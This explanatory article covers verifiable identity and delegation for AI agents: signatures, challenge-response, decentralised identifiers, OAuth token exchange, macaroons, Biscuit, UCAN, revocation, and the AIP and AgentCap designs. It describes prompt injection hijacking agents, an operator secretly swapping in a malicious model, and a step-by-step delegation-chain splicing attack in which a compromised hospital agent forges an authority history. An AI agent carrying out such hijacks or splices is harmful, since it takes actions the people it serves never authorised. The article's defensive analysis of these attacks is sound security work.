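# Verifiable identity for AI agents: signed delegation, vouching and trust in strangers

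## What does a digital signature establish about an agent?

Verifiable identity for AI agents is the use of cryptographic keys and signed statements to let one party check what it is dealing with when the other party is software. An agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as calling online services, paying for things, or handing work to other agents. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that set it to the task. The verifier is the party that checks the agent before dealing with it. The verifier and the agent often have no history with each other, as when a shop receives an order from shopping software it has no record of, or a booking agent asks a hotel's agent to hold a room.

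Websites have long sorted automated visitors by the network address a request comes from and by its "User-Agent" line, which gives the program's name. Both are unreliable, because a program can put any name in that line and the addresses that cloud companies rent out have layers of owners and tenants. Meunier and Major (2026) give these weaknesses as the reason for a new method in which agents sign their requests. Their proposal, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

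### Keys, signatures and a random number

To sign messages, an agent needs a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone. A signing algorithm uses the private key and a message to produce a signature. A checking algorithm then uses the public key, the message and the signature to determine whether the signature is valid. If anyone changes even one character of the message, the check fails. For the scheme to be secure, nobody without the private key should be able to produce a valid signature on a message the key's holder never signed, even after seeing any number of genuine signatures.

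Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm, shows how this can work. Its arithmetic takes place on the points of an elliptic curve, where adding a fixed point B to itself x times is quick, but recovering x from the result is infeasible by any published method on today's computers. The private key amounts to the number x, and the public key is the point X = xB. To sign a message m, the signer derives a one-time secret number r and computes

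R = rB,  c = H(R, X, m),  s = r + cx.

Here H is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number whose value nobody can control, and s wraps around at a fixed large number, as hours do on a clock. The signature is the pair (R, s). The verifier recomputes c and checks that sB = R + cX, which holds for a genuine signature because (r + cx)B = rB + c(xB). A forger who lacks x has to commit to R before learning c, and then cannot find an s that satisfies the equation. The secret r hides x from anyone who reads s.

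Everything below relies on signature algorithms. Current designs for agents specify Ed25519 and ECDSA, which are older than the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly stated that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in those post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect agents' keys.

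A signature on a fixed phrase would be useless as proof of identity, since anyone who recorded it could send it again. The usual cure is challenge and response, which Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose for agents that book and pay on a person's behalf. With a shop as the verifier, a careful version runs like this:

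1. The agent presents its public key, unless the shop already has it on file.
2. The shop draws a random number N, 128 bits long, and sends it to the agent. Cryptographers call such a number a nonce, because it serves only once.
3. The agent signs a message that contains N and the shop's web address.
4. The shop checks that N is the number it has just sent, that the address is its own, and that the signature passes under the public key.

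The random number N stops an eavesdropper from reusing recorded answers. It has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an eavesdropper with a million old answers has roughly three chances in 10³³ that one of them fits. The web address stops a crook from relaying a fresh answer. Suppose the agent visits a crook's fake shop. The crook opens a connection to the real shop, receives N, and passes it to the agent as the fake shop's own challenge. If the agent signs only N, the crook can forward the answer and enter the real shop under the agent's name. If the agent also signs the address it believes it is visiting, the real shop finds the wrong address and refuses.

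### What the shop has learned

After step 4, the shop knows that something able to use the private key answered its challenge within the last few moments. If the same public key passes the test next week, the shop can connect the two visits, and someone who only watched the first can't fake the second. Meunier and Major say a main aim of their draft is to let a site recognize a party it has dealt with before.

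The shop does not know who runs the agent, because anyone can make a keypair in a fraction of a second without permission. The test does not show that the shop is dealing with an AI either, since a person with a short script would also pass it.

The shop also doesn't know which model the agent uses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who registers a valid identifier, builds up a good reputation, and then secretly swaps the model for a malicious one. The key stays the same, so every later signature still passes verification.

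A signature also cannot establish that an agent is honest. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An honest agent can also be hijacked in the middle of a job by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the hijacked agent's credentials remain valid throughout. Subramanian and Sengupta propose keeping the private key in a separate module that the language model cannot read, which makes it much harder for an attacker to extract the key through the model. An attacker could still trick the model into requesting a signature, and protection against that depends on the rules the module enforces.

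Finally, the shop cannot tell how many machines hold the key. A private key is a short string of data, and two machines with the same string produce equally good signatures. Otsuka and colleagues note that an operator can replicate an agent's container image, model or API key indefinitely, "with no cryptographic distinction between the copies". One copy answered the challenge, and a hundred others might have been able to. (An agent that rebuilds itself from saved files at every start poses the same puzzle across time.)

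Deployed systems often simplify the four-step exchange. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, checks shopping agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. In the process Lohe and Allen describe in *Securing agentic commerce*, the agent picks the nonce itself, which saves a round trip. Its request carries that nonce, an identifier for its key, a creation time, an expiry time and a tag that shows whether it is browsing or paying. Cloudflare confirms that the signature fields are present, fetches the public key from a directory if it has no copy, and checks that the current time falls between the creation and expiry times. It then checks that it has not recently seen the nonce, checks the tag, rebuilds the signed text and verifies the signature.

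In the published example, the window is one hour long, and the site detects copied requests within it by remembering which nonces have been used. But the agent chooses both the nonce and the times, so somebody who held the key yesterday could have prepared today's requests in advance. This makes the check weaker evidence of who controls the key now. To prevent this, Meunier and Major allow a site to reject a request and ask for a fresh signature over a random nonce that the site chooses.

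Their draft requires even less. The signature must cover the site's address and a validity period, which the draft recommends limiting to 24 hours, but it doesn't have to include a nonce. Anyone who observes a signature that covers only this minimum can reuse it for a different page or order at the same site until it expires. An agent can prevent most of this reuse by also signing the page address, the type of request and a digest of any contents, but the draft makes this optional.

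Payment companies claim more for the same check. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* makes validating the signature the merchant's primary task and promises that this ensures the request "comes from a trustworthy source". That assurance depends on Visa's directory of registered agents, not on a stronger signature algorithm. A valid signature under a key from the directory shows that Visa admitted the key, so it is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that Visa vets agents well.

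### Names for keys

A public key is awkward to use as a name, so an agent's identifier can instead be a shorter hash of the key. With the common hash function SHA-256, the identifier is 43 characters long. Anyone who has the public key can recompute the hash and check that it matches, but nobody can prove that the identifier is theirs without the private key. Agents can create these identifiers without a registry, and no registry can take them away.

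The drawback is that any record an agent has built up stays with its old identifier when its key changes. Operators replace keys as a routine precaution, and have to when they lose one or someone copies it. A new key hashes to a new identifier, and, as Meunier and Major note, the verifier then "has no way to connect the two".

For that reason, Meunier and Major use the key's hash only as a fallback. Their main identifier is the web address where the provider publishes its public keys. To change keys, the provider adds the new key beside the old one, waits, and then removes the old one, while the address stays the same. But whoever gains control of the address gains the identity, and a stolen key keeps working until each verifier refreshes its stored copy of the list, because the draft has no way to revoke a key immediately. The verifier also has to record which address each key came from.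 Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at its own address, wait for the verifier to store it, and then send a request that names a competitor's address. A verifier that looks up keys by hash alone would find the attacker's key, see a valid signature, and attribute the request to the competitor.

A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given name. Web browsers rely on certificates when they connect to a bank's site. The verifier checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, then uses the agent's public key from the certificate to check the agent's own signature. This works only if the verifier already holds the issuer's key and accepts it without further proof. A key or organisation accepted in this way is called a trust root.

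Existing web certificates could help identify agents. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that a company give each of its agents a subdomain with its own certificate, which Let's Encrypt has made cheap or free. Such a certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain, and anyone can rent one. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF from a security company, outlines a fuller "agent passport" that lists the agent's public key, name and version, its principal, its issuer, a level of assurance and an expiry date. An agent may issue its own passport, but Sharif limits self-issued passports to the lowest level of assurance because no third party vouches for them.

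Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are meant to provide names without one central issuer. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, defines the format. A DID is a string that leads to a "DID document", a file with the subject's public keys and the addresses at which to reach it. Some kinds of DID are made from a public key, which is how Ramil and colleagues describe DIDs, and these inherit the problem with changing keys. Other kinds point to a file on a web domain or to an entry in a public directory, where the owner can replace a key and keep the name. The verifier then depends on the domain or the directory. Subramanian and Sengupta concede this about the directory used by ATProto, a protocol for social networks.

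Verifiable credentials, another W3C standard, carry statements about whoever holds the name. An issuer signs a claim (that an agent passed an audit, say), the holder stores it, and a verifier asks for it and checks the issuer's signature. If the credential names the holder's key, the verifier can also use a challenge and response to check that the holder has that key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the verifier has to rely on the issuer for whether the claim is true. For example, in A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, an operator lists what its agent can do in a file called an Agent Card, which it may sign. Otsuka and colleagues observe that no third party confirms the contents, so a malicious operator can publish any card it likes.

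### Who is asking, and what it may do

Authentication means checking who is making a request, and authorisation means deciding whether that party may do what it asks. A bank can be certain that it is dealing with its customer's agent without knowing whether the customer wants the transfer the agent is requesting. All the mechanisms described so far are for authentication.

An attestation is any signed statement by one party about another party, a key, a program or a machine. A grant is an attestation that gives its holder permission to do stated things. A voucher is an attestation that its subject is genuine or reliable, and it gives no permission. A certificate that ties a key to a name is therefore a limited kind of voucher.

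Subramanian and Sengupta work through an example of a trip for two from Los Angeles to Paris. The traveller signs a statement that lets a coordinating agent, Atlas, arrange the trip within a budget of 5,000 dollars. This statement is a grant, usually in the form of a permission token, a small signed file that lists what the holder may do. It gives an airline no reason to think Atlas is good at its job. If a trade association signed a statement that Atlas had made ten thousand bookings without a dispute, that would be a voucher. An airline that mistook the voucher for a grant would let a well-regarded agent spend the money of someone who had never hired it. The opposite mistake is to treat an unknown agent as reliable because someone gave it a budget, even though the budget may have come from the agent's own operator.

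In theory, Sharif separates identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust into layers, but the passport combines several of them in one document. Along with the key, it contains a level of assurance, which is a form of vouching, and an optional list of capabilities, which a hurried developer could easily mistake for a grant of authority. One issuer signs all of this, though it may know a good deal about the key and little about the rest.

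### Four things called "agent identity"

So far "the agent" has stood for a single thing with a single key. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that people mean by the identity of an agent:

| Sense | What it names | Typical record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and their origin | Model card, hash of the weights | Until retraining |
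| Configured agent | A particular set-up: standing instructions, persona, permitted tools | Agent Card, hash of the instructions | A session or task |
| Workload | One running process on one machine | Short-lived certificate for the process | As long as the process runs |
| Delegated authority | What a person or organisation has allowed | Access token | As long as the grant |

Otsuka and colleagues note that delegated authority differs from the other entries in the table, because a model, a configured agent or a workload can each hold a grant.

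Confusing the model, the workload, the customer's grant and the configured agent leads to mistakes. Suppose a travel company sets up a booking agent on a commercial model and runs three hundred copies of it in the holiday season. One copy, working for a customer, makes fifty reservations at a hotel and abandons them all. The hotel wants to block "the agent". If it blocks the model, it shuts out every other company that uses it. If it blocks the workload, it bars a process that will be gone within the hour and replaced by an identical one. Refusing the customer's grant is right if the customer asked for the fifty rooms. But if the fault lies in the company's standing instructions, the next customer's copy will do the same, and only a block on the configured agent helps. The hotel can't tell from a key identifier in its log which of these it has blocked, because that depends on what the operator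 attached the key to.

The published designs disagree on this point. Sharif requires two copies that run at the same time to have separate identities. In Meunier and Major's draft, one web address can stand for a provider's whole fleet. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal in which the DID document contains a hash of the model's parameters, so any change to the model, even a routine upgrade, voids the identity. Under Meunier and Major's draft, the identity would not show that the upgrade had happened.

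Most organisations have not reached the point of choosing between them. In *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey by the software vendor Gravitee cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. These figures are only a rough guide, because Gravitee sells tools for managing agent traffic and the two percentages may come from different survey questions. Sharif's survey of more than 1,900 servers for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, similarly found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, no signed messages and no protection against replay in April 2026. Sharif also has a stake in the result, having proposed a way to fill the gap.

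An API key is closer to a password than to a private key. A program sends this secret string with every request, so the service sees it each time. If five agents share a key, the service's log shows a single caller. When an order goes wrong, the service cannot tell which agent placed it, and it cannot prove to an outsider that it did not write the order itself.

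## How does authority pass from a person through a chain of agents?

When agents share a password or an API key, the service can't tell which of them is acting. Suppose a traveller asks a software assistant to arrange a trip for at most 500 euros, paid from the traveller's account with a payment service. The assistant passes the hotel reservation to a specialised booking agent and tells it to spend at most 200 euros. If the traveller gives the assistant the account password and the assistant passes it on, either agent can spend the whole balance, because the limits exist only in the instructions the agents received. To shut out the booking agent, the traveller has to change the password, which shuts out the assistant too.

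The alternative is a grant that names both the traveller and the agent. OAuth, the family of standards that lets one app access a user's account at another, has a format for this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An impersonating agent holds a token that makes it indistinguishable from the traveller, although the token may cover only certain actions or a short period. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token records that it is acting for the traveller.

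### A token with two names

Their standard is usually called RFC 8693. It relies on an authorization server, which issues tokens on behalf of a service. To get its own token, the booking agent sends this server the token it received from the assistant, usually with a second token that identifies the booking agent as the actor. It can also state where it will use the new token and what permissions it wants. The server checks what it has received, applies its own rules, and might return this:

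```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.pay.example",     issuer of the token
  "aud":   "https://api.pay.example",       service that should accept it
  "exp":   1796472000,                      expiry: noon UTC, 5 December 2026
  "sub":   "traveller@example.com",         whose authority this is
  "scope": "hotel.pay max.eur.200",         what the token permits
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://booking.example",       who is acting now
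    "act": {
      "sub": "https://assistant.example"    who acted before
    }
  }
}
```

The standard has no field for money, so the 200-euro limit is an invented permission string that the authorization server and the payment service would have to agree on. If they do, the payment service compares a 250-euro bill with the limit and refuses it. The traveller's original token can also contain a "may_act" field that names who may act for the traveller, so the authorization server can reject an agent the traveller never approved.

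The nested "act" entries form only a weak history of the chain. Under RFC 8693, the payment service may base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor, and has to treat earlier actors as information, so it can't refuse the payment on the grounds that it distrusts the assistant. The earlier entries are also unsigned, and *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes how an attacker could combine steps from two genuine tokens into a history that never happened. The server decides whether to include the nested entries at all, but they do record the chain when present, so Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, overstates the problem by objecting that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. In June 2026, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues proposed six profiles in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* to supply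 the missing rules for preserving and checking a path.

### Narrowing a grant without asking the issuer

Under RFC 8693, each hop requires a request to the authorization server. An assistant that splits a trip's tasks among twenty short-lived helpers needs twenty tokens issued, and the server may not recognize a helper from another company. Several token formats avoid these requests by letting the holder narrow a token's permissions on its own machine. They enforce attenuation, the rule that each grant in a chain may narrow the permissions it received but never widen them.

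Macaroons do this with keyed hashes. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed them for cloud services as a replacement for simple cookies. A keyed hash, or HMAC, takes a key and a message and produces a value that nobody without the key can compute. The payment service picks a secret root key K and an identifier for the token, and the parties then add restrictions, called caveats, one at a time:

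s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ 500 EUR")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "merchant is a hotel")
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "amount ≤ 200 EUR")

The payment service computes s₀ and s₁ and gives the assistant the identifier, the 500-euro caveat and s₁. The assistant adds two caveats, computes s₂ and s₃, and gives the booking agent the identifier, all three caveats and s₃. Each hash value is the key for the next, and a macaroon contains only the last one.

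When the booking agent asks for 250 euros, the payment service starts from K, recomputes the hashes and finds that s₃ matches. It then tests each caveat against the request. The amount is below 500 and the merchant is a hotel, but 250 is more than 200, so the service refuses. The booking agent could delete the last caveat, but it would then need s₂, which it can't work out from s₃. Adding the caveat "amount ≤ 250 EUR" would change nothing, because every caveat has to hold.

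A caveat can also require proof from someone else. For example, the assistant might require the traveller's phone to approve each payment. It creates a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one that only the phone can open and one that only the payment service can. If the traveller approves, the phone uses the key to make a second, short-lived macaroon, which the booking agent presents with the first. The agent has to bind the two together before sending them, or a fraudulent service that received the phone's approval could use it elsewhere.

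In this design, only the payment service can verify the token, because verification needs K and anyone who has K can rewrite the caveats. The hotel therefore can't check for itself that the booking agent has money to spend. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this limitation for speed. On their server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, a signature with RSA (the common algorithm then) took 458, and generating a new RSA keypair took 54,000. Speed is now a weaker reason, since Prakash's software creates and signs a complete token with Ed25519 in 18 microseconds, though on a much newer machine.

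Biscuit still lets holders add restrictions but replaces the hashes with signatures, so anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the token. The payment service signs a first block, which also contains the public half of a new keypair, and sends the private half with the token. The assistant uses that private key to sign a second block, which contains another new public key, and passes only the newest private key to the booking agent with the token. The booking agent can therefore add a block but can't replace the assistant's.

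Blocks contain statements in Datalog, a small logic language. As Clever Cloud's *Biscuit tutorial* explains, a block can hold facts, rules that derive new facts, and checks that the request has to pass. In the example, the relevant lines are:

```
block 0, from the payment service:   check if amount($a), $a <= 500;
block 1, from the assistant:         check if amount($a), $a <= 200;
facts about the request:             amount(250);
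```

The check in block 0 succeeds but the check in block 1 fails, so the verifier refuses the payment. In the tutorial's syntax, facts about basic rights can come only from the first block or the verifier. Otherwise the booking agent could give itself new rights by appending a fact.

Macaroons and Biscuits are both bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks) instead makes each grant out to a named key. In the current specification, a release candidate for version 1.0, the example looks like this, with the traveller as the subject throughout:

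```
grant 1   from traveller    to assistant       /pay         amount <= 500
grant 2   from assistant    to booking agent   /pay/hotel   amount <= 200
request   from booking agent                   /pay/hotel   amount = 250
```

The traveller signs grant 1, the assistant signs grant 2 and the booking agent signs the request. The recipient of each grant has to be the issuer of the next, so someone who copies grant 2 can't use it without the booking agent's private key. The policy in grant 2 restricts the arguments of the request, and a value of 250 violates that policy.

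Earlier versions of UCAN put each grant inside the next one. They used JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for signed tokens that encodes its contents as text, turning every three bytes into four. Each further hop therefore re-encodes all the earlier grants and makes them a third larger, so after five hops the traveller's grant takes up more than four times its original space. Prakash's criticism of this growth doesn't apply to the current version of UCAN, which keeps grants separate and has the request refer to them.

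| Format | Who can verify it | Can the holder narrow it alone? | Can the verifier work offline? | Growth with each hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 token | Anyone with the server's public key, if the server signs it | No | Yes, until it expires | One short "act" entry, if the server includes it |
| Macaroon | The service that issued it | Yes | Yes, unless a caveat needs outside proof | The text of the caveats; the hash stays the same size |
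| Biscuit | Anyone with the root public key | Yes | Yes | One signed block |
| UCAN 1.0 | Anyone with the issuers' public keys | Yes | Yes, if it has those keys | One separate signed grant |

OAuth developers want the same ability within their own formats. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a JWT-based token that lists which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Any holder can derive a narrower token offline, and a verifier with the root issuer's key can check it without contacting the issuer.

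### Checking a whole chain

For formats that name the parties, the check is much the same. Let the grants be g₁ to gₙ, where each gᵢ has an issuer, a holder, a scope Sᵢ (the set of things it permits), a start and end time, and an identifier. In the example, g₁ is the traveller's grant to the assistant and g₂ is the assistant's grant to the booking agent. The payment service then does the following:

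1. **Signatures.** It checks each grant's signature under the issuer's public key, and the signature on the request under the booking agent's key. The request should include a nonce.
2. **Links.** It checks that the holder of gᵢ is the issuer of gᵢ₊₁, and that the holder of the last grant signed the request.
3. **Attenuation.** It checks that Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ for every hop. Hotel payments up to 200 euros are a subset of trip payments up to 500. If a grant limits further delegation, the service also counts the hops.
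4. **Expiry.** It checks that the current time falls within the period of every grant. The chain is valid only from the latest start time to the earliest end time.
5. **Revocation.** It checks that nobody entitled to do so has withdrawn any of the grants. If the traveller cancels g₁, then g₂ is worthless too, although the assistant never withdrew it.
6. **Trust root.** It checks that g₁ comes from a key that it accepts and that has rights over this account. A flawless chain from a stranger's key gives no claim on the traveller's money.
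7. **The request.** It checks that the requested action lies within Sₙ.

The booking agent's request for 250 euros passes the first six steps and fails the seventh. If the agent edits g₂ to read 250, the signature check fails. If it signs a new grant of 250 euros to a helper, the signatures and links are valid but the attenuation check fails. If it writes a grant in the traveller's name, the signature check fails because the agent lacks the traveller's key.

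Macaroon and Biscuit verifiers test the request against every restriction in the chain, so the smallest limit applies and the subset comparison in step 3 is unnecessary. This is simpler because comparing two complicated scopes can be much harder than testing one payment against both. But an overly broad sub-grant goes unnoticed until somebody tries to use it.

None of these checks stops the booking agent from spending 250 euros in two payments of 125, because each payment is below the limit of 200. The assistant could also grant 200 euros to each of three booking agents. Each chain would be valid, even though the grants total 600 euros and the assistant's own limit is 500. Attenuation compares a grant with its parent, not with its siblings. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that delegation among agents often branches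 and merges. After reviewing 89 sources, they name limits on combined use as one of the two main unsolved problems in the field. The payment service could enforce such a limit on its own payments by keeping a running total under g₁. But if several services accept the same chain, they need a shared total, and then none of them can decide offline.

### Two designs from 2026

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) combines delegation chains with names for agents and rules for sending tokens over MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. AIP uses a signed JWT for a single hop and Biscuit for longer chains, to which it adds three kinds of block. An authority block sets the permissions, budget, expiry time and maximum number of delegations, which is three by default. Each delegation block names the delegator and the recipient, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the delegation. When the work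 is done, the last agent can add a completion block with the cost and a hash of the result. This block is the agent's own account unless the delegator or a third party checks and countersigns it.

AIP added little overhead in tests. On one laptop, a chained token grew from 444 bytes with no delegation to 2,196 bytes with five, and verification time rose from 0.11 to 0.45 milliseconds in the Python version. In ten runs in which one agent delegated a task to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749, or 0.086%. All the network traffic stayed on one machine, so these figures exclude the time needed to fetch keys from another company's server. The cryptography itself is no obstacle, since the language model takes about a thousand times longer.

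Prakash also tried six kinds of attack a hundred times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. The attacks were a call to a tool outside the grant, one delegation too many, an expired token, a token signed with the wrong key, a tampered token and a delegation without a stated reason. Ordinary signed JWTs stopped all but the excess delegation and the missing reason. Those two break rules that AIP introduces, and an agent can satisfy the rule about reasons with any text. Repeating a deterministic check a hundred times also adds little evidence. The result shows that the software follows its own specification, but it is little evidence of how well the software would resist an attacker who looks for a way around it.

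AIP would not necessarily stop the 250-euro payment. Each token sets a budget ceiling in whole US cents, but according to Prakash, the verifier checks only that the budget is not negative. To enforce the ceiling, the payment service would have to include the actual price in the check and keep track of earlier payments.

AgentCap, by Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, puts a gate between the agent and its tools. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to allow it. If it does, it signs a token for that action, resource, session and stated purpose. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A second component verifies the token just before the call goes through. An agent can delegate its token within the same session under a strict form of attenuation:

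a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

With each delegation, the action and resource stay the same, the budget can't grow, the expiry time can't move later, and the number of further delegations allowed must fall. The verifier works back from the newest grant to the policy engine's key, checking at each hop that the signature is valid and that the grant follows these limits and hasn't been revoked. Verifying a three-level chain took 151 microseconds.

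The traveller's grants don't fit this rule well. AgentCap's budget counts calls, not euros. The resource also can't change, so the assistant can't narrow "trip" to "hotel". The policy would have to define hotel payments as a separate permission from the start.

Suresh and Gao's main tests measured protection against prompt injection. On the 949 attack cases of AgentDojo, a public benchmark, the share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of tasks completed when no attack took place also fell, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from the benchmark's tool and task descriptions, and froze them before the tests. A company with less orderly tools might get worse results. These figures provide little evidence about delegation, which Suresh and Gao tested separately with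 a suite of software tests and nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts. Suresh and Gao leave to future work delegation between separately run organisations, where agents are most likely to be strangers.

### Taking a grant back

Suppose the traveller cancels the trip ten minutes after the assistant has granted the 200 euros. The booking agent still holds a token with valid signatures. A verifier such as the hotel can learn of the cancellation only from a message sent after the token was signed. If the hotel checks the token offline, it doesn't receive that message and can accept a grant that has been withdrawn.

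RFC 8693 leaves a similar gap even though it uses a server. Token exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the traveller revokes the assistant's token, the booking agent's token may stay valid unless the server's operator has built a way to cancel both. Biscuit gives each token a unique revocation identifier, but whoever deploys it has to manage the lists of revoked tokens.

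UCAN has the most detailed rules for revocation. Anyone who issued a grant in the chain can revoke it or any grant further down, so either the traveller or the assistant can cut off the booking agent. They revoke a grant by signing a message that nobody can withdraw. A verifier should store this message even if it has never received the grant, because a dishonest agent may wait until the last moment to present it. The verifier can delete the message once the grant has expired.

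These rules still leave two gaps, both of which UCAN's revocation specification acknowledges. The revocation message has no guaranteed arrival time, and a verifier will keep accepting the grant until it receives the message. Revoking one grant also leaves any others in place. If the traveller had earlier authorized the booking agent to spend 200 euros through a different assistant, that chain remains valid and the agent can still pay. For these reasons, the specification calls revocation "the last line of defense" and recommends using short expiry times and narrow permissions first.

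AIP relies almost entirely on expiry. Its tokens should last less than an hour, and although an agent's published identity file may point to a list of revoked keys, neither version of the software enforces it. At the 2.7 seconds that Prakash's two agents needed for a task, a rogue agent could complete about 1,300 tasks in an hour. Shorter lifetimes reduce the damage but require more frequent renewals, and an upstream party has to be online for each one. Birgisson and colleagues accept a similar requirement with macaroons. The main token can last for weeks if one of its caveats requires a fresh approval, valid for seconds, from a service that checks for revocation.

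AgentCap automatically revokes all of an agent's tokens when its trust score falls below 0.3. Every agent starts with a score of 0.8, and each refused request or abnormal outcome multiplies it by 0.7, so three in a row bring it to 0.27. Revocation takes effect immediately because the same system issues the tokens, keeps the scores and controls access to the tools.

*Agent Delegation Chain*, a September 2026 draft published through the IETF, treats offline checking and an online revocation server as "halves of one design". The traveller's case needs both. The hotel can check the chain offline and hold a room for the booking agent. The payment service has to be online to move the money anyway, so it can look up both grants at that moment and refuse if the traveller has cancelled. Sending an email or deleting a file involves no such second check, so the verifier has to choose between waiting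 for the revocation server's answer and acting on a grant that may have been revoked.

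## How can every signature be valid and the chain still mislead?

A payment service can check a whole delegation chain to confirm which keys signed which grants and that the request falls within those grants. The check can still give a false picture of what happened before the request arrived. An authorization server may have combined two genuine tokens into a record of a delegation that never happened, or an agent in the middle may hold a key that lets it rewrite the limits it was supposed to pass on. Even if the record and the limits are correct, the last agent in the chain may be following a stranger's instructions.

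### A history that never happened

In late February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) wrote to the IETF's OAuth working group about a weakness in token exchange under RFC 8693. The attached report, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, gives the example of a hospital with two legitimate delegation chains. In the first, Dr Patel, an oncologist, uses a notes agent, which hands work to a lab results agent. In the second, Dr Kim, a radiologist, uses an imaging agent, which hands work to a report generator.

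Now suppose an attacker takes over the notes agent. The notes agent requests a token exchange and sends Dr Patel's token, which it holds for its normal work, together with the report generator's credential. The authorization server checks each signature, finds both valid, and issues a token like this:

```
{
  "sub": "dr-patel",                  whose authority this is
  "act": {
    "sub": "report-generator",        who is acting now
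    "act": {
      "sub": "notes-agent"            who acted before
    }
  }
}
```

The server's signature on this token is genuine, but nobody authorized the report generator to act for Dr Patel. The hospital set up the generator to work with radiology images, but the token could now give it access to cancer patients' records. RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to check that the two inputs belong to the same job.

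The notes agent could get the report generator's credential in two ways. It might copy the credential from a log or a shared system, in which case the report generator took no part and an auditor who later reads the token will blame the wrong agent. Or the report generator might be an accomplice that logs in as itself and hands over the result. Then the names in the token are in the right order, because the notes agent did pass on the work, but it had no permission to do so.

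Chhaya says companies will use the history of earlier actors for audits or to check that a human started the job, despite the caveat from Jones and colleagues that those actors are "informational only". The caveat also doesn't cover the hospital case, where the entry that should not be there is the report generator. The report generator is the current actor, and the standard lets services rely on the current actor. The optional "may_act" field gives better protection, since the server could reject the report generator if Dr Patel's token didn't name it.

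Chhaya rates the weakness as critical for systems that rely on the chain, but the evidence for that is thin. Chhaya worked the attack out from the text of the standard, with help from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and reports no test against a running server. The attacker's gain is also limited, because a hijacked notes agent can already read whatever Dr Patel's token opens, and the splice itself doesn't widen the token's permissions. The splice matters when a service gives some agents special treatment. In another of Chhaya's examples, a company's agent reverses faulty software releases and normally runs only after an engineer has declared an incident. A service that trusts this agent for that reason could accept a spliced token when no engineer has declared an incident.

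### The working group's replies

Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a draft for agents that act on users' behalf, agreed that the standard had a gap but saw a practical problem with listing every permitted agent in advance, because an agent often discovers which helpers it needs only while it is working. Dissanayaka suggested that the agent ask the authorization server for a new token each time it wants to add a helper. The server would apply its policy or notify the user to ask for approval, and the new token's audience field would name the helper. At the next exchange, the server would accept a credential only from the agent named in that field.

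This rule blocks the hospital splice, since Dr Patel's token would name the notes agent and the credential belongs to the report generator. Chhaya then looked for ways around the rule. In the most worrying one, the notes agent could first ask for a token that names the report generator. If the server issues it without checking whether the notes agent may bring in that helper, the names will match and the rule won't block the splice. Comparing names also gets harder when a service runs many copies of an agent, because the token may name "agent-x-service" while the credential belongs to "agent-x-instance-47". An agent with a refresh token, which it can trade for new access tokens, might also keep renewing its access after the user has withdrawn consent.

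The extra check requires a round trip to the authorization server at every hop, and if that server goes down, agents can no longer delegate to each other.

Jeff Lombardo, a security architect at Amazon Web Services, opposed new mandatory rules. Lombardo argued that whether an agent may pass work on depends on the deployment, so the server's operator should weigh the risk. A compulsory record of the chain would also reveal past dealings to later recipients. Chhaya answered that operators can't weigh a risk that nobody has told them about, and asked only that the standard name the attacks. Chhaya knew of no mainstream authorization server that checks the integrity of delegation chains. Still, both wanted more security guidance and thought the detailed rules belonged in a separate document.

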